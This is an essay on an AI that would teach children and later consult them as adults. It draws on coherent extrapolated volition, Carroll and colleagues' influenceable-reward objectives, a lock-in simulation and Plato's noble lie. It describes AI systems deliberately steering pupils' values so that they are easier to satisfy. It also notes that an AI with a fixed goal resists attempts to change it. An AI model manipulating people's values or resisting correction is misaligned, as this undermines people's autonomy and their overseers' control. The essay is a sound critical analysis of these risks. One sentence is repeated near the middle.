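# AI as teacher of the generations it will later consult

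## What does it mean for an AI to teach the people it later consults?

Some proposals for a very powerful AI have it act on what the people living under it judge to be good, and keep consulting them over the years. AI systems also teach children. If a single AI did both for several decades, it would end up following the judgements of adults whose opinions it had helped to form when they were children. Nobody has built such a system, but the idea has precedents. The rulers in Plato's *Republic* educate the people they rule, and elected governments run schools that teach their future voters.

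### An AI that acts on its own authority

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch opens an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom with much the same definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance. This definition doesn't specify who decides what the AI does, which is partly how Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies such systems. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarises his categories: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of goals that may lie far in the future. A sovereign need not have power over a country; an AI that did an office job on its own initiative would count.

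A genie that works as a tutor carries out an order, such as teaching a class fractions by Friday, and then stops. Someone else picks the next lesson and so has a regular chance to notice if the pupils are picking up strange ideas. A sovereign tutor has a goal and decides for itself what to teach, to whom and for how many years. Bostrom thinks the difference between the two is small, and it shrinks as orders get broader. A genie told to "educate the nation's children" has most of a sovereign's freedom.

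People might stop making AIs wait for approval because someone has to be there to give instructions, and an AI that pauses until a human understands each decision may be too slow to compete with one that does not. *Superintelligence 15* adds that a human who asks to preview the AI's plans can see only a summary, and an AI that has unknowingly misunderstood human values will not know which details to point out. A genie, meaning an AI that carries out commands, also depends heavily on whoever gives them, and that person may be foolish or cruel.

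### Why designers would point it at human judgement

A sovereign AI needs a target, which is whatever its designers have it serve. The obvious way to set one is to list good things. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) argues that this fails even if the technical side goes perfectly. Human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, and an AI with ten of them on its list would pursue those ten with enormous power and disregard the rest. It might, for instance, keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. The programmers may also be wrong about the ten, and an AI with a fixed goal will resist anyone who tries to change that goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve the original one. The paper also argues that it would be unfair for programmers to have a bigger say in the future than anyone else.

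*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes the same case with an example. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Designers today could be just as wrong by the standards of their descendants. The entry also explains why people who disagree might accept a procedure instead of a list of values. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to build an AI that reasons well from evidence, since each expects the evidence to support their own view.

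One proposal is therefore to make the AI's target the considered judgements of the living population. The AI learns those judgements by consultation, which may mean votes, surveys, organised deliberation or its own predictions of what people would say. This approach also has drawbacks. Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers are still the ones deciding to hand the decision to humanity. He also took seriously the possibility that only a fifth of people care about fairness and that the rest would vote for rules allowing the torture of artificial minds. He refused to write a bill of rights into the design to prevent this, and would at most have let one person look at the result and switch the AI off. Such a design depends heavily on what people happen to value, and therefore on whatever made them value it.

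### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's version of the target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI acts where these wishes agree and leaves matters open where they diverge.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same idea to moral questions and to everyone. For example, someone may want revenge now but predictably stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.

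The words "grown up farther together" bring upbringing into the formula. Yudkowsky explained that the AI should work out how people would develop together, under the social forces that make them kinder, rather than what each person would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. The AI computes this imagined upbringing and then consults it. An AI that teaches children gives them a real upbringing, which could differ a lot from the imagined one.

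Yudkowsky saw that the result of extrapolating a child's mind depends heavily on the upbringing one imagines. If the AI extrapolated a six-month-old baby from the baby's mind alone, he argued, the result might not be a human adult, because the expectation that babies turn into people is in their genes and their parents rather than their minds. He suggested that humankind might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there, which means somebody else would have to raise the child for those twelve years.

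Whether an AI following CEV would end up consulting its own pupils depends on when it consults people. Yudkowsky started from the people alive when the AI begins its work, and Arbital includes very young children among them, partly because they will live in the future that the AI makes. If the AI calculated CEV only once, on the first day, it would not yet have taught anyone. But Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a first procedure, which could replace itself with something better, and he expected a gradual change to direct voting as people became wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. The voters would then include everyone who had grown up under the AI. The Arbital entry describes a related problem. It rejects having the AI predict what civilisation will believe in a thousand years and act on the prediction, partly because "the AI itself impacts this".

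However, Arbital reserves CEV for an autonomous superintelligence whose builders are confident that they can align it with a complicated goal, and recommends something far more limited for a first attempt. Yudkowsky also did not picture CEV as a teacher. He guessed that people would be worse off if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because he thought they ought to invent their own philosophies. He asked for a CEV that would "shut up and help", which a superintelligence running a school can hardly do.

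### The loop, step by step

The loop has four steps:

1. The AI teaches a cohort, meaning the children born in the same year or span of years.
2. The cohort reaches adulthood.
3. The AI consults its members along with all other adults.
4. Their answers help to set what the AI does and what it teaches the next cohort.

If an AI teaches a child, Hanna, for an hour each school day from the age of six, and there are 190 school days a year, it will have taught her for 2,280 hours by the time she is eighteen.

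She spends some of those hours on stories, and over the years she reads forty with an old person in them. In thirty, the old person lives among friends in a pleasant residence, and in ten, with a son or daughter. All forty describe lives that people really lead. At nine she asks whether her uncle is wrong to move away from her grandfather, and the AI asks what she thinks and helps her reason about it. When she debates at fourteen whether grown children owe their parents care at home, the AI sets out both sides fairly, and she finds one more natural.

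At eighteen, Hanna answers her first consultation, in which the AI asks every adult how to divide effort between helping families care for the old and building more residences. She thinks about it for an evening and chooses the residences. Enough people agree, so the AI builds them, and fewer of the next six-year-olds live with a grandparent. The AI bases its idea of a normal old age on what adults now endorse, so it gives these children thirty-two stories about residences instead of thirty.

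The AI has not lied to Hanna, and her answer is sincere. A better survey would record that answer more precisely, but it would not show how much the AI can learn from it beyond what it taught her. It may learn a good deal. Perhaps residences really are better for most old people and Hanna has learned this, in which case her schooling met the "knew more" condition. Even without the AI's teaching, her family and town would have shaped her view by the time she was eighteen, so the AI would still have had no uninfluenced opinion to consult.

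An AI that teaches also selects, in a sense, the population it answers to, because it changes the values those people hold. It does this without choosing who is born or who may vote. If an AI struck its critics off the electoral roll, anyone with a copy of the old roll could show that it had changed the set of people it consults. Teaching leaves the roll unchanged, so the same comparison would not reveal its influence.

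### Three ways the influence can arise

Hanna's thirty stories out of forty could have come about in quite different ways.

In deliberate steering, the AI picks the stories to make her favour residences later. For example, residences may be easier to provide, and an AI that scores itself by how well it satisfies people might prefer them to want what it can easily supply.

When the influence is unintended, nobody picks that proportion. The AI may draw on a library that leans towards residences, or imitate the stories that earlier pupils liked.

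In ordered steering, a person or body other than the AI wants the result. It might be a ministry that hopes to save money on payments to family carers, a company that builds residences, or a parent who wants the opposite result and asks for forty stories about families. The parent's case is the least alarming, since most people accept that parents may pass on their views. A genie is especially open to ordered steering because it does whatever its commander asks. A sovereign is open to it mainly while its designers are building it, or if someone gains the power to change its goal.

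Hanna's reading list would look the same in all three cases, so no one could tell from the list alone which one occurred, yet the remedy depends on the case. A rule against manipulation addresses deliberate steering, and a check on who gives the AI its orders addresses steering that someone ordered, but neither does much about influence that nobody intended.

Unintended influence is also the case with the closest present-day analogue. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who consult one AI while the AI learns from them. Each person estimates the same unknown number from noisy private measurements and from the AI, which pools what people tell it and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as outside evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns their inflated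 confidence and passes it back to them in the next broadcast.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate, λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, and N − 1 the number of people. Each round of exchange multiplies the confidence that the AI and the people borrow from each other by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, the private measurements eventually outweigh the borrowed confidence and the estimates converge on the truth. If it is more than 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially while the evidence from private measurements grows only at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. A huge population does not automatically do so, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

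They also simulated the process with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority" that only summarised the agents' own views. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions that began in two camps formed one tight cluster after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the researchers found lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after new versions were released, though in some cases diversity rose.

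This is weak evidence about schooling. The simulated agents are not people, the real users were not pupils, and a question such as who should care for the old may have no true answer for a group to miss. The mechanism is still worth considering because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The pupil treats the AI teacher's view as independent evidence, and the AI later treats the grown pupil's view the same way, though each view partly reflects the listener's own.

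### Why children are not just easier adults to persuade

Suppose Hanna's seventy-year-old grandfather reads the same forty stories. He nursed his own mother at home, so he can compare the stories with what he remembers and decide that they leave something out. He can also switch the AI off and ask a neighbour.

At six, Hanna has few earlier convictions to compare with what she is learning. Her idea of an ordinary old age comes partly from the stories she would need to check. Her parents, her school or the state chose her teacher, and she cannot leave.

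These are differences of degree. Hanna's grandfather is an independent source, meaning an influence on her that the AI does not control. An adult who gets all his news and advice from one AI has given up much of the grandfather's advantage. Hanna may also change her mind at twenty-five, and how much of a childhood lesson lasts that long is an empirical question. I still expect the gap to be large, mainly because a child can do little about a teacher she has come to distrust.

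 The gap is probably still large, mainly because a child can do so little about a teacher she has come to distrust.

The ordinary rule for dealing with adults also fails here. Yudkowsky proposed that if someone has heard the argument for being helped and still disagrees, the helper should accept that decision. He mentioned parents and children as an exception that society recognises, and called such exceptions dangerous. A six-year-old's teacher has to decide many things before the child is able to disagree about them. An AI could therefore respect every adult's refusal and still have had twelve years of influence over what the next generation of adults would think to refuse.

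## Why would a well-intentioned AI teacher change its pupils' values?

Even a well-meaning AI that taught Hanna for twelve years could change her values without intending to, by its own choice, or because it was ordered to. It might also leave them much as her family and town would have made them.

### Every lesson carries values

Say the AI has forty minutes to teach Hanna's class about the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.

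One lesson opens in Nottinghamshire in 1811, with a stocking knitter who no longer earns enough to feed his children. The AI calls the machine-breakers protesters. It explains that Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and reads out part of Lord Byron's speech against the law. The pupils write a letter from the knitter to his member of Parliament, and the AI praises the ones who capture his fear. The lesson ends at York, where the authorities hanged seventeen men.

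The other lesson opens with a poor family buying cheap stockings. The AI calls the machine-breakers rioters and describes William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner whom Luddites shot dead in 1812. The pupils work out how much more cloth a mill could finish with the new machines, and the AI praises the ones who get the sum right. The lesson ends with the cotton clothes that working families could buy a generation later.

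Everything in both lessons is true, but they differ in their examples, in one word of description, in what the AI praises and in what it leaves out. The first omits the price of cloth, and the second omits what happened to the knitters. If Hanna is later asked in a consultation how much support to give people who have lost their jobs to machines, she might remember the frightened father from the first lesson or the price from the second. One lesson probably won't affect her answer much, but several hundred that lean the same way might.

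The AI could give a better lesson by teaching both versions, but it would still have to decide which one comes last and whether they deserve equal time. Teaching both also passes on a value, that people should hear the other side before they make up their minds. Most people would be glad for children to learn that, but a parent who thinks some questions have only one decent answer would object.

Psychologists have found similar effects in other settings. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how people come to want things and concludes that systems which structure people's interactions "are never neutral". In a classic experiment, people were more willing to choose a medical treatment when researchers described its results in terms of survival rather than deaths, although the odds were identical. People also tend to like an option more after they have chosen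 it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. Children have weak preferences on many of the questions a teacher asks them, so asking a class to pick a side in a debate may help create the opinions it seems to bring out.

An AI can even change its pupils' values without teaching any content. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which researchers added simple software agents to a network of people. The agents only encouraged certain pairs to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the whole network. An AI that decides which pupils work together has similar power. None of this research measured an AI teaching children for years, so it is much better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

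### A target that the AI can move

An AI teacher could change its pupils' values unintentionally, as a side effect of teaching. It could also have a reason to change them if it aims at a target such as the considered judgements of the living population, because changing what people value changes the target.

An AI resists changes to a fixed goal, so one that wants to serve human values should want to keep serving them, which seems reassuring.

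However, the goal of serving whatever people value refers to something outside the AI. Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have pointed out that an AI with this goal can change what people value without changing the goal itself. Similarly, someone determined to obey the law can campaign to change it without breaking it. An AI could give people what they want this year, persuade them to want something else by next year, and then give them that, serving their values the whole time.

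Some values are easier to satisfy than others. A population that agrees on a few simple wants is much easier to please than one that disagrees about housing, religion and the care of the old, where many people will always be dissatisfied. The AI can also be surer that it has understood simple, shared wants. An AI that scores itself by how well it satisfies people therefore scores higher when people have such wants. The extreme case is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, for people who have come to want nothing else. In a school, the AI could achieve a milder version by raising children who are content with whatever it already supplies.

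Human values can be changed only so far, but ordinary institutions have changed them a great deal. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in the United States, persuaded their members to give up sex, and the sect has almost died out. A superintelligence no more persuasive than churches and schools could still change people's values substantially.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the same problem about a design that he favours. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. They start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from what people do. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell argues that this uncertainty will keep AI systems safe because they will need guidance from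 people.

An AI can become more certain of what people want either by studying them or by making their preferences simpler. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of social media, where algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks will learn to make users more predictable instead of just adjusting to what they like. How far real platforms do this is disputed.

According to the essay *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, Russell also asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to start preferring B. This gives an adult a good reason to refuse such a change, but it protects Hanna less at six, when she may not yet have a preference to defend. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last third of the book, reports that Russell thought designers could avoid the danger of an AI controlling people's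 preferences. Five years after the book, he co-wrote a paper that examined eight possible objectives for such an AI and found serious drawbacks in all of them.

### Twelve years of history lessons

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an AI choosing actions over time. The model has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and one reward function that scores the results. The paper adds the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and lets the AI's actions change it. The same action a can then get different scores, R(a | θ), depending on the state of mind from which the person judges it. The AI's designers therefore have to decide which state of mind to use for scoring before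 the AI can add up a total.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The example adapts easily to a pupil. Suppose an AI teaches Hanna history for twelve years. Each year, it either leaves in the doubts and arguments or tells a heroic saga about her own country. Hanna starts out wanting the doubts, and scores a year of them at 10 and a year of saga at −100. After a year of saga, she scores saga at 100 and doubts at −100. If the AI goes back to teaching doubts, she returns to her original view.

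The obvious way to count is to add up the scores Hanna gives each year, based on her state of mind at the start of that year. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Twelve years of doubts earn 12 × 10 = 120. Twelve years of saga earn −100 in the first year, because Hanna still wants doubts when she judges it, and 100 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 1,000, so the AI teaches the saga. The saga would score lower than doubts over two years (0 against 20) but higher over three (100 against 30).

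They also prove a more general result for a simple case with two states of mind, where one action moves the person permanently from the first to the second. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The early loss is fixed, so the gains from a long enough future will exceed it. Hanna's first year of saga scores 110 less than a year of doubts, but each later year scores 90 more, so two later years are enough to make up the loss. A child's schooling gives an AI more time to make up such a loss than most relationships do.

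Final reward uses Hanna's state of mind at the end to score all twelve years. At eighteen, she scores those years at 1,200 if she has been taught only sagas and at 120 if she has been taught only doubts. Sagas now score higher even if her schooling lasts a single year. This is the objective closest to consulting a cohort that the AI has taught. Carroll and colleagues think it also resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them.

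They compare eight objectives in all. The table applies them to Hanna, following their results for Bob.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI teaches Hanna |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hanna's in each year | Saga |
| Final reward | Hanna's at eighteen | Saga |
| Initial reward | Hanna's at six | Doubts |
| Myopic reward | Hanna's this year, with no thought for later years | Doubts |
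| Privileged reward | Those of one version of Hanna whom the designers think is right | Depends on the version |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Hanna would have given if the AI had done nothing | Doubts |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hanna's in each year, but the AI must leave her views to develop as they would have without it | Doubts |
| ParetoUD | All versions of Hanna, none of whom may do worse than if the AI had done nothing | Doubts |

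Coherent extrapolated volition falls under privileged reward in this scheme. Whether it protects Hanna depends on what the AI thinks a wiser Hanna would want.

Carroll and colleagues show why we can't yet conclude that designers should choose one of the five objectives that leave Hanna with her doubts. They keep the numbers and change the story. In the new story, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges at first, but wants them once they have given her some energy.

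In the school version, a boy hates reading practice (−100) and mildly enjoys being left alone (10). Once he can read, he loves it (100) and would hate to go without (−100). The five objectives that kept the saga away from Hanna now leave him unable to read, while the real-time and final reward objectives teach him to read. The designers can't distinguish propaganda from learning to read from the numbers alone, so they have to judge which changes are good.

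Adjusting Hanna's scores wouldn't settle the problem. If turning her into a lover of sagas is so bad, the original Hanna could score the first saga at −2,000, and the total would come out right. But the later Hanna could raise her scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues use this to question whether scores from different states of mind belong on one scale. They also admit that their examples are simple and prove only that each objective can fail. The examples don't show how often a real AI would find such a strategy, though a superintelligence seems more likely to find it than a chatbot.

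### An AI that cares about present values or about influence

The incentive argument applies to an AI that gains when people's later selves are satisfied, not to every AI that cares about people. An AI whose goal is to serve people's current values gets no credit for satisfying new ones, so it has no reason to make people easier to please. That goal is the initial reward in the table, and it does keep the saga away from Hanna.

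One of its three drawbacks is lock-in. If Hanna has already learned at home to love sagas when she starts school, the AI will go on telling them, and if she loses interest, it will try to bring her back. Asking her again later may not help, because by then she may just repeat the preference that the AI has kept in place.

The objective can also push people away from the values it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he is a poet he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. Parents and teachers run a similar risk when they hold a sixteen-year-old to what she wanted at nine.

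The third drawback is that someone has to choose the date from which the AI takes the values it serves. If it serves the values of the adults alive when it starts work, later generations get no say, and those adults may have had no opinion on questions that nobody had yet asked.

Designers could instead penalise the AI for changing people. Three objectives protect Hanna by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. For a film recommender, doing nothing might mean listing films by date. For the teacher of a six-year-old, it is hard to define. If nobody else teaches her, she will not learn to read, and if her parents or a human teacher step in, they will bring their own slant. Carroll and colleagues accept that this comparison is hard to pin down in practice, and they advise special caution wherever it is, which plainly includes schooling.

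Shortening the AI's planning horizon would help prevent some kinds of influence. An AI that plans only a week ahead will not make pupils less satisfied this year to make them more satisfied over the next eleven. But it also could not teach anything that takes longer than a week, such as algebra. A short horizon can even create problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that optimizes only for the next click and so serves clickbait, although this later reduces the user's trust. Similarly, a tutor that optimizes only for whether a pupil is pleased today would probably do her homework for her.

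A more promising idea is to ask people about how their values change as well as about the values themselves. Hanna might welcome losing an argument and resent having been worn down by sagas, even if she ends up with the same opinion. Philosophers and economists call such attitudes meta-preferences. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent them directly, and the researchers suggest that a better model should. Asking about them could help a lot in telling persuasion from manipulation when the pupil is an adult. But a young child has few views about fair persuasion, and she will learn most of what she comes to believe about it from the people and machines that teach her.

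### Doing as it is asked

An AI teacher can also change its pupils' values just because someone asks it to, even if it has no interest in the result. Most people may support the request, and it would be strange for an AI teacher to refuse all requests of this kind. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Aristotle thought moral education should train people's desires through habit, and theorists of democracy have argued that institutions should develop fairness, tolerance and a willingness to take part in public life. Health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

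The wording of the request makes a large difference. A ministry could order the AI to use the second Luddite lesson, the one that opens with cheap stockings. Parents, journalists and opposition politicians could then read it and complain. If the ministry instead asked the AI to ensure that four-fifths of school leavers welcome new machinery, the AI could use whatever works for each child, and each lesson might look unobjectionable on its own. Carroll and colleagues observe that rewarding an AI for a chosen influence on people is already fairly simple, while preventing influence that nobody wanted is much harder.

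A company might want only subscription renewals and have no wish to change pupils' values. An AI that pursues renewals could still find that pupils stay longer if they come to dislike difficult books or feel uneasy about deciding things without it. Carroll and colleagues expect this commercial pressure to make the problem worse, since their eight objectives already go wrong when the designers care only about the user's welfare.

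Parents' requests differ, with one family wanting stories about duty to grandparents and another wanting stories about independence, so their effects on a whole cohort partly cancel out. A ministry's order moves all pupils' values in the same direction, so its effect is likely to show up more clearly when the AI later consults them. If a family and the ministry disagree, the AI has to choose between them. An AI that follows the considered judgements of the living population would presumably ask that population which to obey.

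The most powerful instruction could therefore come from the consultation itself. Adults who think well of their own values may ask the AI to pass them on to the children, and the AI would be doing its job by complying. When those children are consulted as adults, they may well ask for the same. Even if they were highly satisfied, that would not show that the arrangement was good for them. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI can become very effective at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

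## What does Plato's Republic show about rulers who educate the people they rule?

Adults who are pleased with their own values may ask for schools that pass them on, and their children may grow up to ask for the same. Plato's *Republic*, which dates from about 375 BC, describes a city that works like this, except that its rulers start the process unasked. Socrates and two younger men, Glaucon and Adeimantus, design an ideal city to find out what justice is. Philosophers rule this city, soldiers defend it, and farmers, craftsmen and traders feed and supply everyone. Socrates calls the rulers and soldiers together "guardians". The numbers in brackets are Stephanus numbers for passages from Plato and Bekker numbers for passages from Aristotle, both of which are page references that nearly all editions share.

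### Stories before reasons

Socrates starts with the stories told to small children. A young mind takes whatever impression an adult stamps on it (377b), and he adds that opinions formed at that age tend to be permanent (378d–e). He doesn't want children to hear just any story from just anyone, so the founders set patterns for the poets to follow, censors reject stories that break them, and mothers and nurses tell the approved ones (377b–379a).

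Socrates cuts much of Homer from the education of future guardians. Stories may not show the gods fighting one another, because the guardians should find quarrelling shameful (378b–c). They must show the gods causing only good things (379b–380c) and never deceiving anyone (382e–383a). Socrates also cuts frightening verses about the afterlife, because soldiers should fear slavery more than death (386a–387b). He keeps only two of the Greek musical modes, the Dorian and the Phrygian (399a).

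A child who grows up on this material learns to love and hate the right things before she can grasp the reason, and she welcomes the reason as familiar when it comes (402a). This is a serious defence of the scheme, since every child acquires likes and dislikes before she can argue about them, and if the city doesn't choose the stories, whoever happens to tell them will. But a child who grew up on bad stories would find bad reasons just as familiar, so she can't tell from that familiarity which kind of upbringing she had.

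The schooling isn't harsh. Music balances physical training, because a person who only exercises ends up hating discussion and getting his way by force (411d–e). Early lessons should be a kind of play, since children don't retain what they are forced to learn (536e–537a). Training in philosophical argument doesn't begin until age thirty. Socrates thinks young people treat refutation as a sport, and that after losing enough arguments they stop believing what they learned as children (538c–539c).

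### Testing for beliefs that stay put

Socrates would choose the rulers from among the guardians by watching them from childhood (412c–414b). The rulers need to be people who never lose the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. Guardians could lose it through theft, when someone argues them out of it or they forget it; through force, when pain or grief changes their minds; or through sorcery, when pleasure or fear does (413b–c). So Socrates would test them with tasks in which they might forget or be fooled, with hard labour, and with frightening things and then pleasures, as trainers lead colts into noise to see if they shy. Those who keep the conviction throughout become rulers.

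Socrates says that people give up a false belief willingly when they learn better, and lose a true one against their will (412e–413a). But the examiners can apply this distinction only if they already know which beliefs are true. If the city had taught its guardians something false about what is good for it, a candidate who reasoned her way out of that belief would fail, because the examiners would conclude that she had lost a true belief against her will.

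In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper objected to this kind of selection in general. He argued that authorities tend to pick those who believe and obey over those who doubt, so a school that tries to choose future leaders will mostly choose mediocre ones. The selection in the *Republic* is somewhat less crude, because the final candidates must be able to defend their idea of the good against every objection (534b–c). But they reach that stage only after decades of tests that removed the people most likely to object.

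### The noble lie

Socrates next proposes a founding myth (414b–415d). Paul Shorey translates his term for it as "noble lie" in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, and Benjamin Jowett as "royal lie" in *The Republic of Plato*. In the better-known half of the myth, a god has mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. The classes are not strictly hereditary. A craftsman's child who has gold in her rises, and rulers must demote their own children without pity if they find brass in them.

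The other half of the noble lie matters more here. The rulers tell the citizens that their upbringing and education were a dream, and that they were really growing inside the earth, their mother, so they should defend the land and treat one another as brothers and sisters (414d–e). People who believe this also believe that nobody educated them. An adult who knows that a ministry chose her history lessons can make some allowance for its influence, but these citizens don't know there is any influence to allow for. An AI teacher could leave its pupils in nearly the same position without lying, since few adults remember which stories they heard at six.

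Glaucon doubts that the first generation would accept the myth, but thinks their sons and later descendants would (415c–d). The grandchildren would only have heard about the schooling that the first generation remembers.

Socrates also hopes that the rulers themselves will come to believe the myth. In another scheme, they knowingly deceive people. They want the best guardians to have children together, so they hold marriage festivals with a rigged lottery, and the less favoured blame their luck instead of the rulers (459d–460a). The rulers keep this secret because the guardians might otherwise rebel (459e). If the rulers surveyed the guardians about marriage, they might get entirely sincere answers, with many complaints about bad luck and none about the policy.

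Plato gives only rulers the right to deceive, which he compares to a doctor's right to prescribe drugs (389b). He considers a citizen who lies to the rulers worse than a patient who misleads his doctor (389c). The rulers can therefore expect citizens to be honest with them without owing the same honesty in return.

Near the end of Book VII, Socrates says the quickest way to found the city is to send everyone over the age of ten into the countryside and raise the remaining children away from their parents' habits (540e–541a). This would immediately remove nearly everyone whose views the rulers had not shaped. An AI that only taught would leave the parents at home and able to vote. Most of the adults it consulted in its first years would have grown up without it, and they could still remove it from the schools.

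### What the citizens' agreement can prove

After describing the city, Socrates looks for its virtues. Wisdom belongs to the rulers, courage to the soldiers, and moderation, which Shorey translates as "soberness" and Jowett as "temperance", to everyone. The city is moderate because rulers and ruled "are of one mind as to who ought to rule" (431d–e). Socrates compares this agreement to voices of different strength singing the same tune (432a). He finds it hard to say whether moderation or one of the other virtues does most to make the city good (433c–d).

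Education clearly produces the soldiers' share of this agreement. Socrates compares their training to preparing wool so that it holds its dye. The training lets them take in the laws so firmly that pleasure, pain, fear and desire cannot wash the laws out (429d–430b).

Socrates gives a less clear account of why the farmers and craftsmen agree to be ruled, because the schooling he designs is for guardians. Pomona College's *Plato on Moderation and Justice* (2019), a course handout, raises the question of whether they are moderate because the wise few control their desires (431c–d) or because they accept that the few should be in charge (432a). An answer on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers reply to the public, compares them to a person's appetites, which run to excess unless reason rules them with their agreement. On either reading, the rulers have helped shape what these people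 think. The myth is meant for the whole city, the ban on impious poetry covers young and old (380b–c), and in the city's first years the philosophers raise every child under ten.

Citizens' acceptance of their rulers is weaker evidence of good rule if they would also have accepted bad rulers. As an invented example, suppose that when rulers don't educate them, citizens accept their rulers in 16 of 20 well-ruled cities and 4 of 20 badly ruled ones. An observer who thinks a city is equally likely to be well or badly ruled, and then learns that its citizens accept their rulers, should raise the chance of good rule from 50% to 80%. If the rulers run the schools, and citizens accept them in 19 of 20 well-ruled cities and 18 of 20 badly ruled ones, learning of this acceptance raises the chance only to about 51%. Learning that the citizens don't accept their rulers would be stronger evidence, since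 it would lower the chance to about 33%.

The agreement about who should rule shows that the city is unlikely to have a civil war, and perhaps that its people don't feel oppressed, but it can't show that they are right.

### Knowledge in place of consent

Plato could accept all of this, because he never uses the agreement as evidence that the rulers deserve to rule. He defines moderation as agreement between the naturally better and the naturally worse about which of them should rule, so Socrates must know who is better before he can call the city moderate.

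The rulers' authority rests on their knowledge. At fifty, the few who have passed every test see the good itself and use it as a pattern for ordering the city (540a). They govern as a duty and would rather be doing philosophy (540b). They may not own land or even touch gold (416d–417b), so they can't profit from what they teach. When Adeimantus complains that the guardians will have a miserable life, Socrates replies that he is aiming at the happiness of the whole city, not of one class (420b). On this view, a citizen's opinion about the good has no more authority than a patient's opinion about a diagnosis.

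Plato is also scathing about the alternative, in which teachers learn what the crowd likes and sell it as wisdom. Socrates compares them to a keeper who studies the moods of a large, powerful animal, then calls whatever pleases it good and whatever annoys it bad, without knowing which things really are good or bad (493a–c). The comparison also fits an AI that aims for whatever people currently approve of, though it fits less well if the AI asks for their considered judgements after a long discussion.

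Popper's main reply was that people should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than asking, as Plato did, who should rule. He read the myth as propaganda and the expulsion of everyone over ten as a sign of what happens when reformers insist on starting from a clean canvas. He thought the city as a whole was an attempt to stop political change.

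Some of this criticism is unfair. The myth lets talented children rise, and its first half encourages citizens to care for one another. Plato also presents the city as a pattern that may never exist on earth (592a–b). But even on the most generous reading, the problem of checking the rulers remains. Nobody needs to check philosophers who know the good, but if they are mistaken, the stories, the tests and the late start on argument make it unlikely that anyone will find out. The defence therefore depends on the claim that the rulers know the good, which the city's arrangements stop its people from examining.

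### Aristotle's case for common schooling

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, also wanted public education, but for reasons that don't require philosopher-rulers. In Book VIII of the *Politics*, he argues that each constitution depends on a certain character in its citizens, which establishes and then protects it (1337a). Democracy, for example, depends on a democratic spirit. His second argument is that virtue takes practice and a city has a single end, so education should be public and "one and the same for all." In his day, each father had his children taught privately, however he liked. Aristotle thought this a mistake because citizens belong to the city, and he praised Sparta for recognizing this. The philosopher Randall Curren links both arguments to Plato's *Laws*, a later dialogue than the *Republic*.

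The first argument gives any kind of government good reason to run schools. An oligarchy that followed it would raise children content with oligarchy. Aristotle says that a better character always produces a better constitution, but judging which character is better requires some other standard. By the first argument, an AI that governed would also have good reason to raise people who liked AI government.

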